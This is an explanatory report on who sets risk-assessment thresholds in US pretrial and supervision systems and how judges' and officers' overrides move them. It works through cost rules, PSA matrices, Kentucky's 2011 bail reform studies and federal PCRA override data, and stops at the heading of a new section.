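# Who sets a risk model's operating threshold, and how institutional demand moves it

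## What an operating threshold is and who can set it

A risk model is a formula or computer program that estimates how likely it is that, for example, a defendant will miss a court date, a patient has an irregular heartbeat, or a post breaks a platform's rules. Its output is a score. Before a court, hospital or company can use the score, someone there has to set the operating threshold, which is how high the score must be for staff to act on it.

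Choosing the threshold is separate from building the model. Statisticians can build a model from past cases and measure how well it ranks people without deciding what should happen to someone with an estimated risk of 30%. An institution can also move the threshold later without changing the model. So police, prosecutors, legislators, managers and customers who want more or fewer people flagged can still press for a different threshold after the model is built. Most of the well-documented cases come from US courts, jails and prisons, many of which publish their scoring sheets and decision rules.

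### Scores, false alarms and misses

Take 1,000 defendants awaiting trial, and suppose a model correctly sorts them by their risk of a new arrest if a judge releases them. For 400 of them the risk is 5%, for 300 it is 15%, for 200 it is 30% and for the remaining 100 it is 50%. If the court releases everyone, police will arrest 20 + 45 + 60 + 50 = 175 of them again before trial. Suppose the court instead detains everyone at or above some threshold:

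| Threshold | People detained | New arrests prevented | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| 30% | 300 | 110 | 190 | 65 |
| 15% | 600 | 155 | 445 | 20 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 175 | 825 | 0 |

A false alarm here is a jailed person whom police would not have arrested again if released, and a miss is a released person whom they do arrest again. The model is the same in every row.

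Statisticians usually express the two errors as rates and call the pair an operating point. At the 30% threshold, the court jails 190 of the 825 people who would have stayed out of trouble (23%) and releases 65 of the 175 who would not have (37%). At the 15% threshold, the rates are 54% and 11%. Unless it finds a better model, the court can lower one rate only by raising the other.

Missed cases are easier to see than false alarms. When a released defendant commits a crime, there is an identifiable person and often a victim. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so analysts have to estimate the number of false alarms from similar defendants whom judges released.

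### The cost rule

Which row is best depends on how bad each error is. Write p for a person's risk, C_FA for the cost of a false alarm and C_miss for the cost of a miss. Detaining the person carries a 1 − p chance of a false alarm, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Releasing the person has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Detention is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when (1 − p) × C_FA ≤ p × C_miss, and solving for p gives the threshold:

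p ≥ C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is as bad as R false alarms, the threshold is 1/(1 + R). *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), a paper on fairness in working AI systems, uses chemotherapy as an example. A doctor who would accept four needless treatments to avoid one untreated cancer should treat every patient whose risk is 20% or more.

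This version assumes that correct decisions have zero cost. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), on detecting the heart condition atrial fibrillation, drops that assumption by subtracting the cost of the matching correct decision from the cost of each error. The formula keeps the same structure and is still sensitive to its inputs. When the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 5.5%, the best threshold falls from 38.1% to 21.8%, with no change to the detector. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the simpler formula to donated kidneys, where the choice is whether to keep an organ in the normal allocation sequence. It considers cost ratios from 0.1 to 9, which give thresholds from 91% down to 10%.

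For the 1,000 defendants, lowering the threshold from 50% to 30% prevents 60 more arrests and adds 140 false alarms, so it is worth doing only if a miss is at least as bad as 140/60 = 2.33 false alarms. Lowering it further to 15% prevents another 45 arrests and adds 255 false alarms, which raises the break-even ratio to 5.67. A court that thinks a miss is as bad as four false alarms should therefore choose the 30% threshold and detain 300 people.

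We can also use the cost rule to infer how a court weighs the two errors from whom it detains. A court that follows the rule and detains exactly those 300 people is acting as if a miss were between 2.33 and 5.67 times as bad as a false alarm, even if nobody there has ever stated a number. If it then moves to a 15% threshold, with the same model and the same mix of defendants, it has changed its view of how much a needless detention matters. Data can show how many people of a given kind come back to court, but they can't determine how harmful a burglary is relative to a month in jail, so somebody has to judge that.

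### The capacity rule

Many institutions start by counting the beds, officers or appointments they have, rather than by weighing harms, and flag as many people as will fit. A jail with 300 places for the 1,000 defendants would take the 300 with the highest risk, which happens to put the threshold at 30%. If the county closes 200 of the places, the threshold rises to 50%, though nobody has changed their mind about the harm of crime or of detention. Whether a defendant is detained also depends on who else is arrested. If the jail still had all 300 places and police brought in another 100 people with a 50% risk, the newcomers would displace half of the 30% group, who would be released.

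The US National Criminal Justice Association (NCJA) describes sheriffs' offices that use the local risk tool to draw up a release grid when jail space runs short, so that the people with the lowest risk leave first. A few counties used a tool for more than one kind of release decision and told interviewers that it still needed to be validated, or checked against real outcomes.

Either rule can give the wrong threshold, even by its own standard. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines services where a flag only prompts someone to come forward. In its example, each of 100 people requests the service with a probability of 10%, or 60% if flagged. A threshold based on how bad each kind of error is flags the top 40 and generates 30 requests. If there is room for 40 people, ten places go unused, and flagging the top 60 would be better. If there is room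 for only ten, and the places go to requesters at random, people with lower needs crowd out people with higher ones, so the provider should flag only the top 30. That still generates more than enough requests to fill the places, so matching requests to capacity would be wrong too. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the achievable benefit. People do not apply to be detained, so this seems more relevant to support services and supervision than to jail beds.

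### The Public Safety Assessment and its matrices

Real pretrial tools are more complicated than the example, because several scores and rules come between the risk estimate and the decision. Arnold Ventures, a US philanthropy, built the widely used Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico*. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* lists the tool's nine factors, which cover age, the current charge, pending charges, past convictions, past incarceration and missed court dates. From these, the tool produces separate scores of 1 to 6 for failure to appear (FTA) and new criminal arrest (NCA), and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest.

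The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, but the rules forbid users from doing so, to avoid mistakes. Suppose a 30-year-old man is charged with theft. He has one other pending charge, a misdemeanor and a felony conviction, both nonviolent, and two missed court dates in the past two years. He has never been sentenced to incarceration. Under the points table in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), his FTA points, for the risk of missing court, are 1 for the pending charge, 1 for having a conviction and 4 for the missed dates. The total of 6 converts to an FTA score of 5. His NCA points, for the risk of a new arrest, are 3 for the pending charge, 1 for each type of conviction and 2 for the missed dates. The total of 7 converts to an NCA score of 5. He has 2 points towards the violence flag, which requires 4.

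Multnomah County, Oregon, explains that a PSA score describes patterns among groups of people with similar scores and does not give a probability for any one person. To apply the cost rule, a county would need to know how often local people with each score miss court or get arrested. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* says that new users do not have this information, which means a county writes its first rules without it. The guide suggests that new users look at results from the places that supplied the development and validation data, where people with a 1 on both scales succeeded about 90% of the time, and adjust once they have their own figures.

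Those rules take the form of a recommendation matrix, a grid with one score along each side and an action in each box. The actions differ from place to place. With an FTA score of 5 and an NCA score of 5, the man charged with theft falls in Risk Level 5, the highest, in the City of New Orleans' undated *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, which recommends a detention hearing. For the same scores, New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) recommends release, with a phone call and a meeting every other week plus electronic monitoring or home detention (provided the theft is an indictable offence, roughly a felony). Leaving aside flags and charges, this is the only pair of scores that falls in the top category of one grid but not the other. Anyone with a 6 on either scale gets a detention hearing in New Orleans and "No Release Recommended"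 in New Jersey. A hearing can end in release, so the two labels are not quite equivalent.

New Jersey is stricter than New Orleans in some cases. One example is a 19-year-old charged with a violent felony who has one pending charge and no convictions or missed court dates. He scores 2 for failure to appear and 4 for new criminal activity, and he has exactly the 4 points needed to trigger the violence flag. In New Orleans, the flag raises him one risk level, from Level 3 to Level 4, where the recommendation is release under intensive supervision. In New Jersey, a flag together with a violent current charge leads to No Release Recommended, whatever the other scores.

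Dane County, Wisconsin, took a third approach. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the county's matrix, since changed, that recommended cash bail if either score was 5 or more or if there was a violence flag, and a signature bond (release on a signed promise) otherwise. The researchers also used 1,891 cases from a randomised trial there to look for a better rule for the flag. The result depended on how much weight they gave to a new violent arrest. With a low enough weight, they could safely classify more people as lower risk, but with a high weight their method kept the existing rule.

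Local differences of this kind are common. Lowder, Kamara and Kent (2023), in *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, collected matrices from 29 Indiana counties that all used the same risk tool. The counties differed in how they structured the grid and which release and supervision options they offered, and the matrices gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk assessment. Based on how often judges typically follow such advice, Lowder and colleagues estimate that the risk assessment explains only 20% to 36% of the variation in decisions.

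### Who can set the threshold

The developer has the first say, but it controls the score and can only advise on what follows from it. The core requirements in Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) forbid users to alter the nine factors, the points or the conversion into scores. The document covers the matrix under "best practices" instead. It advises that a matrix should never include detention or financial conditions, on the grounds that the law determines who is eligible for detention and the matrix should be used only after a judge has decided on release. New Jersey's 2024 framework nevertheless has a No Release Recommended category.

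A legislature can write the threshold into law, as Kentucky's did, or fix the outcome for particular charges. New Jersey statutes require a recommendation against release for certain gun offences, regardless of the defendant's risk scores.

Most of the remaining choices fall to courts and agencies. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research recommends that a local team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff, pretrial officers and victim services fill in the matrix. Several of these people have a direct interest in where the threshold is set. It also recommends that the team take account of the supervision the county can afford and consider revising the matrix when resources change, which indirectly applies the capacity rule. In New Jersey the courts publish the framework, but they too respond to outside events. In November 2024, a month after the legislature created two new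 burglary offences, the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2024) changed its rule on arrest complaints and the courts added the offences to the framework's charge lists.

The last person who can set the threshold is the front-line user, normally a judge in a pretrial case. Judges keep their discretion under the PSA, and a judge who regularly departs from the recommendation is in effect applying a different threshold.

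### California's attempt to assign the job

California's Senate Bill 10 (SB 10), which the governor signed on August 28, 2018, is unusual in naming a public body to set the cutoffs between risk levels. The law would have replaced money bail with a system of release based on risk. Thomas Hiltachk's *Request for Title and Summary for Proposed Referendum* (2018) has the full text attached. Legislators defined low, medium and high risk only as a "minimal", "moderate" and "significant" level of risk, without numbers. A panel would match these words to the scores of whichever tools the courts used. The Chief Justice would choose its seven members: four experts in scoring pretrial tools, at least one of whom had to know about bias, and three judicial officers with expertise in criminal law.

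The panel's cut points would strongly affect who was released before their first court appearance. The local assessment service would release low-risk people without asking a judge. It would have no power to release high-risk people, who would stay in jail at least until that appearance. For medium-risk people, it would follow a rule written by the local court.

Although the law let the panel set the cut points, the legislature and local courts would also have controlled part of the threshold. The legislature listed a dozen other grounds that barred the service from releasing someone regardless of score, including arrest for a violent felony, a third arrest for drunk driving in ten years, and a case already pending at the time of arrest. Local courts could add exclusions for medium-risk people, but could not exclude all of them. Draft rules in the Judicial Council of California's *Criminal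 Procedure* (2018) would have required each court to review its local rule every year and report on whether it affected some groups more heavily.

The law never took effect. Hiltachk, a lawyer, requested a referendum the day after the governor signed the bill. The law was then on hold until the vote, as PPIC's *Reforming Pretrial Justice in California* (2020) recounts, and a rejection would leave money bail in place. In November 2020 voters rejected the law by 9,358,226 votes (56.4%) to 7,232,380 (43.6%), according to the California Secretary of State's *Statement of Vote* (2020). The question on the ballot was whether to replace money bail, so the result is weak evidence of what Californians thought of the panel.

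### Five places where a threshold can move

The man charged with theft, with his two scores of 5, gets a recommendation of release with electronic monitoring or home detention in New Jersey. There are five ways to turn that into detention without any change in his record or his risk:

1. Change the points per factor. A pending charge adds 3 points towards his NCA score. If it added 5, his total would be 9 and his score 6, which means No Release Recommended.
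2. Change the cut points. A score of 6 starts at 9 points. If it started at 7, he would reach it with the points he already has.
3. Change the matrix, by writing a different action in the box for two scores of 5.
4. Add a bypass rule. New Jersey already raises the recommendation by one step for certain weapons charges, and one step up from electronic monitoring is No Release Recommended. Putting theft on that list would be enough.
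5. Override the recommendation. After a hearing, the judge detains him anyway.

The effective threshold, the level of risk at which people are actually treated differently, results from all five. If the institution publishes the relevant document, an outsider can spot the first four by comparing its old and new versions. Overrides don't change any document, so to find them someone has to compare the recommendations with the decisions case by case and count the differences.

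## Kentucky: a cut-off set by law and judges who departed from it

In 2011 Kentucky's legislature set a legal threshold for money bail but let judges depart from it case by case. Economists have since compared what legislators asked for with what judges did. The wording of the rule has barely changed, so Kentucky is a good case for studying how overrides alone can move an effective threshold.

### The 2011 law

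Kentucky's jail and prison population had grown for a decade, and legislators passed House Bill 463 partly to bring it down. The state already had a risk tool, the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer interviewed the defendant, filled in the assessment and phoned a judge, who set bail in a few minutes. McKay (2025) reproduces the scoring sheet in *Who decides*. It has twelve questions and a maximum of 24 points. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate and 14 or more is high.

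Someone with a pending case (7 points), a misdemeanor conviction (2), a missed court date in an earlier misdemeanor case (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) scores 13, which is moderate. If the officer cannot verify that this person has enough to live on, the score is 14, which is high. The judge heard only the level, so could not tell a 13 from a 6, which is also moderate.

From June 8, 2011, Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) tied release to the risk levels. A court "shall" release a low-risk defendant on a promise to return or on an unsecured bond, which requires no payment up front. A moderate-risk defendant gets the same release, but the court must consider added conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The statute has no equivalent rule for high-risk defendants. It also doesn't define the levels in points, so the threshold of 14 came from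 combining the legislators' words with the cut points on the officers' scoring sheet.

"Shall" applies only once the court has decided that the defendant is low or moderate risk, and a judge can disagree with the tool about that. Kentucky General Assembly's *An Act relating to the criminal justice system*, passed in 2012, told courts to consider the risk assessment "along with" other factors. It also let courts refuse this kind of release to anyone they considered a flight risk or a danger. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that a judge could override the recommendation just by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

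Writing for Kentucky's public defenders in June 2011, Preston (2011) predicted that courts used to being strict would either break the new law or end up "bending the new laws to fit their current practices". He advised colleagues to appeal early and often.

The legislators set a threshold far from judges' existing practice. In the months before the law took effect, 90% of cases scored low or moderate, but judges released defendants without money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a recommendation matching that practice would have covered scores below 4, rather than below 14. The legislature was in effect asking judges to accept many more misses to avoid false alarms.

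### Stevenson's study: a small rise in releases that faded

Megan Stevenson, then a law professor at George Mason University, published the first major study of the reform in the *Minnesota Law Review* in 2018. It used records of more than a million criminal cases and an interrupted time series, a method for detecting a break in a trend at the date of a change.

In the months after the law took effect, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020), and by more for those with low or moderate scores. The law had a much smaller effect on how many people got out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on the same reform, calculate that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation. It actually rose by four points, from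 63% to 67%.

The 13 and the 4 measure different things. Many people who get money bail pay it and go home, so dropping the payment changes their finances but not whether they are in jail. Those who can't pay stay in jail. McKay describes a man in Fayette County who could not pay his $7,500 bail on drug, traffic and gun charges in 2018 and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Within a couple of years the small gain had disappeared, and the overall release rate was lower than before the reform. The change in the type of bail lasted longer, but more than half of it had disappeared by the beginning of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson told The Intercept.

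Kentucky law set one threshold, but the averages hide that in practice nearly every judge had their own. According to Stevenson and Doleac, some judges released more than 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and others almost none. The median judge did so for 37%, and so overruled the legislature's default about two-thirds of the time.

### Albright's study: isolating the recommendation

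House Bill 463 ran to about 150 pages and made several changes at once. It directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanors, which changed the mix of people in jail. It also required judges to hear the risk level, which had been optional. Stevenson measured the effect of the whole bill, while Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation.

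Albright used about 131,000 initial bail decisions from March 18, 2011 to June 30, 2013, when the tool's scoring did not change, and left out offences affected by the new citation rule. The court data included only risk levels, so Albright calculated each defendant's points from the answers to the questions.

One comparison, before and after June 2011, uses high-risk defendants as the control group because they got no recommendation in either period. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk cases relative to high-risk ones, an increase of about half from a starting level of 31%. The effect appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

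The other comparison is between cases just below and just above the cut-off. After the law, a case with a score just under 14 was 12.7 points more likely to end in release without money bail than a case with a score of 14. Some of this gap is unrelated to the recommendation, because judges also heard "moderate" for the lower score and "high" for the higher one, and people just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences already existed before June 2011, and the gap then was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves about 6.2 points. Since 16% of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, this is an increase of about 40%.

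That estimate could still be too high. If some judges never asked for the risk level until the law made them hear it, part of the 6.2 points comes from the label. Albright checked this at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If the label has the same effect on every judge who hears it, judges were already using it in 7.9/9.9, or 80%, of cases. Writing L for the effect of the label at the upper boundary, the effect of the recommendation is then

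R = 6.2 − 0.20 × L

L must be between 0 and 8.1, because 80% of the label's effect cannot exceed the old gap of 6.5 points. R is therefore between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30% to 40%.

The weak point is that the period before the law covers less than three months, so the estimate of the old gap at the upper boundary is noisy. The estimated effect for cases near the cut-off has also come down from 50% in an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Albright 2024), and McKay's account repeats that earlier figure.

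Albright's conclusion sounds more optimistic than Stevenson's, but their results are consistent. Stevenson found a 13-point rise in release without bail and Albright found a 15-point rise, which are close given that the studies cover different groups and periods. Stevenson also measured how many people left jail, and followed cases until 2016, by which time much of the effect had worn off, while Albright's data stop in mid-2013. Even after the 15-point rise from 31%, judges still set money bail in more than half of the cases where the legislature recommended against it.

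### Why a recommendation might change a judge's mind

The recommendation contained no new information for a judge who already knew the risk level. Albright's explanation is that it made some mistakes less damaging to the judge.

Suppose a judge cares only about blame and regrets. Money bail has a cost to the judge if the defendant can't pay and stays in jail. Release without money bail has a cost if the defendant then misses court or gets arrested again, because the public can see the mistake. Write q for the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, p for the chance of misconduct after release, C_jail for what a detention costs the judge and C_blame for what a bad release costs. The judge sets money bail when

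p > q × C_jail / C_blame

This is the cost rule from the previous section, with the judge's own costs in place of society's. If q is 50% and a bad release hurts the judge five times as much as a detention, the judge sets money bail for anyone with a risk above 10%. If a recommendation from the legislature halves C_blame by letting the judge share the blame, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the defendants and the predictions are the same.

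Some anecdotal evidence supports this. Albright cites reports that after bail reform in New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Conversely, officials can be criticized when bail departs from a risk assessment. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who later killed, and part of the criticism was that the bail did not match the assessment.

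The data are evidence that recommendations do more than pass on information, but weaker evidence that blame explains their effect. The statute uses the word "shall", so some judges may have changed their decisions simply because they thought the law required it, which would produce the same jump in June 2011.

The theory also doesn't explain why the effect faded. The recommendation was still in place in 2016, so judges should still have been able to point to it. Perhaps it protected them less than they had hoped. Stevenson and Doleac emphasise that Kentucky's judges are elected, and that voters are commonly thought to punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime but hardly notice needless detentions. Albright also cites research in which judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. Judges kept facing this kind of pressure after the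 law passed, which seems a plausible reason for them to drift back, though neither study tests it directly.

### The rule that stayed and the threshold that moved

In their use of money bail, Kentucky judges moved a long way towards the legislature's threshold in 2011 and then a good part of the way back. The statute does not reflect this reversal. FindLaw's text, current as of January 2025, has the same provisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants as the 2012 act.

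The legislature fixed the words "low" and "moderate", but the score ranges for each came from the tool, which Kentucky replaced in July 2013. Some of the change between then and 2016 could come from the new tool sorting people differently. This is unlikely to explain all of the change, since Stevenson and Doleac date the fall in the overall release rate to within a couple of years of the reform.

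Virginia had a similar experience with sentencing. To relieve crowded prisons, its legislature asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the 25% of nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. Legislators therefore based the cut-off on prison capacity. Stevenson and Doleac found that the diversion rate among eligible offenders hardly changed after Virginia adopted the tool statewide, going from 34% to 33%. The strictest judges diverted about 20% of the people whom the tool recommended for diversion, and the most lenient diverted almost 70%.

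### Racial differences in departures

In the 2024 version of the paper, Albright estimated the effect of Kentucky's recommendation separately for Black and white defendants. She found that Black defendants gained less than white defendants with identical scores, although a statewide recommendation is supposed to treat people with the same score alike. The gap between the two groups in release without money bail therefore widened after the reform, even though the reform made judges more lenient overall.

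Most of this came from differences between judges. Those who saw more Black defendants were less likely to respond to the recommendation, which is consistent with Stevenson's earlier work on differences between places. So the gap could widen even if each judge treated Black and white defendants identically. Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed areas may have felt the recommendation gave them less political cover, but this is a guess about motive. The 2025 version leaves the racial analysis out of its main text.

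A statewide average is therefore not enough to monitor overrides. Kentucky's average moved in the direction the legislature wanted, at least for a while, but it hid a widening gap.

### Whether judges know something the tool does not

The judges' departures can be defended because the Kentucky tool uses criminal record, address, income and the class of the charge, but hardly any information about the incident itself. A judge who hears that a defendant threatened to go back to the victim's house has a good reason to ignore a moderate score. On this view, overrides are corrections, and a judge who never departed from the tool would be doing the job badly.

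Some overrides must rest on private information, but it is hard to explain most of Kentucky's pattern this way. Before June 2011, judges set money bail in 69% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The recommendation and the rest of the package lowered that rate by 15 percentage points, more than a fifth, without giving judges any new facts about the incidents. If judges had been acting on strong private information in those cases, a suggestion from the legislature should not have changed their minds.

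Albright looked separately at the easiest cases, people arrested for misdemeanors who had a score of zero, which means no convictions, no pending case and no missed court dates. Before the law, 66% of them were released without money bail, and that share then rose by 14 to 15 points. The third who got money bail before the law may have done something alarming that the scoring sheet missed, but that seems unlikely. Judges also differed widely from one another. Caseloads vary from county to county, but probably not by enough to justify one judge waiving money bail for 70% of low- and moderate-risk defendants and another for almost nobody.

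The outcomes for people judges released are less conclusive. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* reports that 79% of people released before trial appeared in court, including 63% of those with the highest risk of missing it, and that 89% of those released in 2018 faced no new charges before trial. These figures suggest that release usually goes well, but they cover only people judges chose to release. If judges are good at spotting danger, the people they held would have done worse. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose after the reform. Some increase is likely whenever a court releases more people, so this does not show that judges chose the right cases to override.

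A proper test has to estimate how the detained people would have behaved if released. Economists have done this in one US bail system, where cases reach judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm at their own discretion, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made more use of relevant private information and reacted less to highly salient events. The defence is therefore right about some judges, and abolishing overrides would remove their corrections as well as the other judges' mistakes.

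Evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is more favourable to judges. The county ran the randomised trial of the PSA that Ben-Michael and colleagues used in their work on the violence flag. For each defendant, chance determined whether the judge received the PSA's scores and recommendation. Receiving them made little difference overall to the judge's decisions. In later work on the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and that following the tool automatically would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge.

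The trial tested a different tool in a single county, so we can't use it to judge whether Kentucky's judges were right to depart from theirs. It does show that low compliance is not proof of bad judgement. Kentucky's recommendation was backed by statute and changed decisions substantially, at least at first, while Dane County's came from a local matrix and hardly changed them. This is roughly what we should expect if Albright is right that recommendations can protect judges from blame, but the two places differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

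## Officers' overrides in federal supervision and local pretrial services

A probation or pretrial officer usually fills in the scoring sheet before a case reaches a judge, and in many places the officer can also change the result. Unlike judges, who depart from risk tools in open court, officers do so in offices and jails, where few outsiders can watch.

Officers' overrides come in two kinds. In a policy override, which is close to a bypass rule, the agency's rules assign a category of people, such as everyone convicted of a sex offence, to a different level from the one they scored. In a professional override, an officer decides that the score is wrong for a particular person. A policy override can move the threshold for a whole group at once, and anyone with a copy of the rules can find the override there. Professional overrides may cancel each other out, so they move the threshold only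 if most of them go in the same direction.

### Federal supervision after conviction

US federal probation officers supervise people who are on probation or have left prison. They score each person on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which has 15 items and a maximum of 18 points. A score of 0 to 5 is low risk, 6 to 9 low/moderate, 10 to 12 moderate and 13 or more high. The level determines how closely the officer supervises the person.

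Federal policy allowed overrides for sex offences, persistent violence, severe mental illness, and young people with long records. To override for any other reason, the officer had to write a justification. A supervisor had to approve each override, and the policy stated that overrides should be relatively rare.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues, 2020) examined 259,571 people whose first assessment took place between August 2012 and July 2017. Officers overrode the risk level for 10.6% of them. The table shows how many people were rearrested within two years, and how accurate the risk levels were before and after the override. Accuracy is the chance that someone who is rearrested has a higher risk level than someone who isn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing would score 0.50.

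| Type of override | People | Arrested within two years | Accuracy of original level | Accuracy after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sex offence | 12,321 | 13.6% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 23.8% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Professional | 13,228 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 15.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

About 99% of the overrides raised the person's level. Professional overrides usually raised it by one step, but officers moved 93% of the sex-offence group directly to the high level, including most of those who had scored low. By overriding one person in ten, officers increased the number of people in the sample at the high level from about 22,000 to about 39,000, while the cut point stayed at 13.

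There is little sign that officers were detecting risk that the tool had missed. Cohen and colleagues cite an earlier study of 58,524 federal assessments, in which people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original level. Officers were often counting the same facts twice, which may explain this. More than half of the reasons they gave for professional overrides were things the tool already measures, such as drug problems and criminal history. A few reasons were unrelated to risk. For example, some officers raised a person's level because a court had ordered location monitoring, which takes more work.

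Closer supervision might have prevented some arrests, which would make a correct override look like a mistake. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overridden group's arrest rate is 15.0% under either set of levels. This argument is weak because both rates are based on the same people and the same arrests. Still, supervision would have had to cancel out the extra risk almost exactly to produce the earlier study's result.

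A better defence of the sex-offence policy is that a missed sex offence is much worse than a missed theft. If so, a lower threshold is justified for people likely to commit a sex offence, and a study that counts arrests of any kind can't show that the policy was wrong. However, part of the official rationale was that a general tool might not work for this group, and later research found that the PCRA does predict their general and violent reoffending. The federal courts have since changed the policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a level.

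Officers commonly raise more risk levels than they lower, but not everywhere. In a Canadian study of 3,646 people, which Cohen and colleagues also cite, officers lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and accuracy still fell among the overridden cases.

Upward overrides and double counting probably occur in bail decisions too, because pretrial officers also see the details of the charge and risk blame for misses. The accuracy figures do not carry over, because the PCRA predicts arrests over two years among convicted people, rather than missed court dates or arrests before trial. A false alarm also has very different consequences, since it means more meetings and checks for someone under federal supervision but can mean jail without a conviction for a defendant. The federal evidence is better than most bail evidence in one respect, because people stay in the community whatever level they get,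 so researchers can observe what happened to those whom officers moved up.

### How pretrial officers change a recommendation

For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people about how pretrial tools work in practice. Twenty-six were supervisors or data analysts in 11 states, and the other 48 were in Virginia, where most were pretrial staff and 16 were public defenders. Riley also visited eight jurisdictions, shadowing officers and attending bail hearings. Interviews like these are good evidence of what officers do and why, but not of how often they do it.

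Virginia's tool has eight factors worth up to 14 points, and the total is converted into one of six risk levels. A matrix called the Praxis combines that level with the type of charge. Officers can influence the outcome at three stages.

An officer's scoring can change the recommendation a defendant receives. Under the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), defendants count as employed if they regularly work at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that the minimum was 30 hours and that odd jobs did not count, although a colleague in the same agency used the correct figure. Suppose a man with a past conviction (2 points) and a pending case (2 points) is charged with a violent felony and works 25 hours a week. His score of 4 puts him at Level 2, and the matrix recommends release under close supervision. An officer who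 applies the 30-hour rule adds a point for unemployment, which moves him to Level 3, where the matrix recommends detention.

This could be an honest mistake, but some officers adjust the answers on purpose. One officer, speaking about employment and drug history, told Riley that when a defendant is on the cusp, "I will go back and play with it". The change usually made no difference to the result. When it did, the officer sometimes kept it and sometimes didn't.

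At the second stage, an officer can override the matrix by entering a different recommendation, with a reason. The state requires each agency to agree with the matrix at least 85% of the time. When local staff asked for a common list of grounds for overrides, the department replied in its *VPRAI/Praxis Frequently Asked Questions* (2018) that they should decide case by case and get a supervisor's approval.

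Finally, the officer can leave the recommendation unchanged and write comments for the judge under "Mitigating / Aggravating Considerations". These don't count towards the 15% allowance, and Riley describes them as a way around that limit. The state manual forbids officers to count alcohol when they score drug abuse, but it gives a long history of alcohol abuse as its example of an aggravating comment. Officers elsewhere have similar options. In one place with no formal override policy, the head of pretrial services went to judges' meetings, brought them cake, and arranged for them to receive her supervisors' written accounts of each case. Kentucky calculates its scores in state-run call centres, which leaves less room for local interpretation, but officers there still write reports that can sway a judge.

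Some defendants never get a score. Virginia's tool requires an interview in jail, and pretrial staff suspected that some jail officers falsely reported that defendants had refused the interview, to avoid arranging it. A public defender said that courts then held the missing score against the client.

### Why officers override

Some of the officers' reasons were protective. One thought that a homeless daily heroin user with no family would come to more harm outside jail than inside. This officer was using a broader definition of risk than the tool, which predicts missed court dates and new arrests. Others worried about how little they knew, for example about someone charged with arson who had no record.

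Many of the reasons had more to do with avoiding blame. One officer never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offences because of the "optics". Another did the same in rape cases so that any release would be the judge's responsibility, saying "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me". Albright suggested that Kentucky's judges respond to the same incentive, but here officers use their recommendations to shift the blame to the judge. If the judge then hesitates to go against an officer who advised detention, the defendant faces two cautious decisions in a row.

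Prosecutors add to this. Officers in one agency had so many uncomfortable exchanges with prosecutors, mostly over domestic violence and child sex offences, that the agency started printing a disclaimer on its reports. In it, the agency explained that a computer generated the recommendation, which was not the opinion of any staff member.

Judges and managers also put pressure on officers, in different directions. Some Virginia circuit courts did not want pretrial staff to make recommendations, according to the department's 2018 answers, and the department told officers there to record "No Recommendation". State managers mostly push officers to follow the matrix. They questioned one officer about his frequent overrides but never sanctioned him.

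### How many overrides are too many

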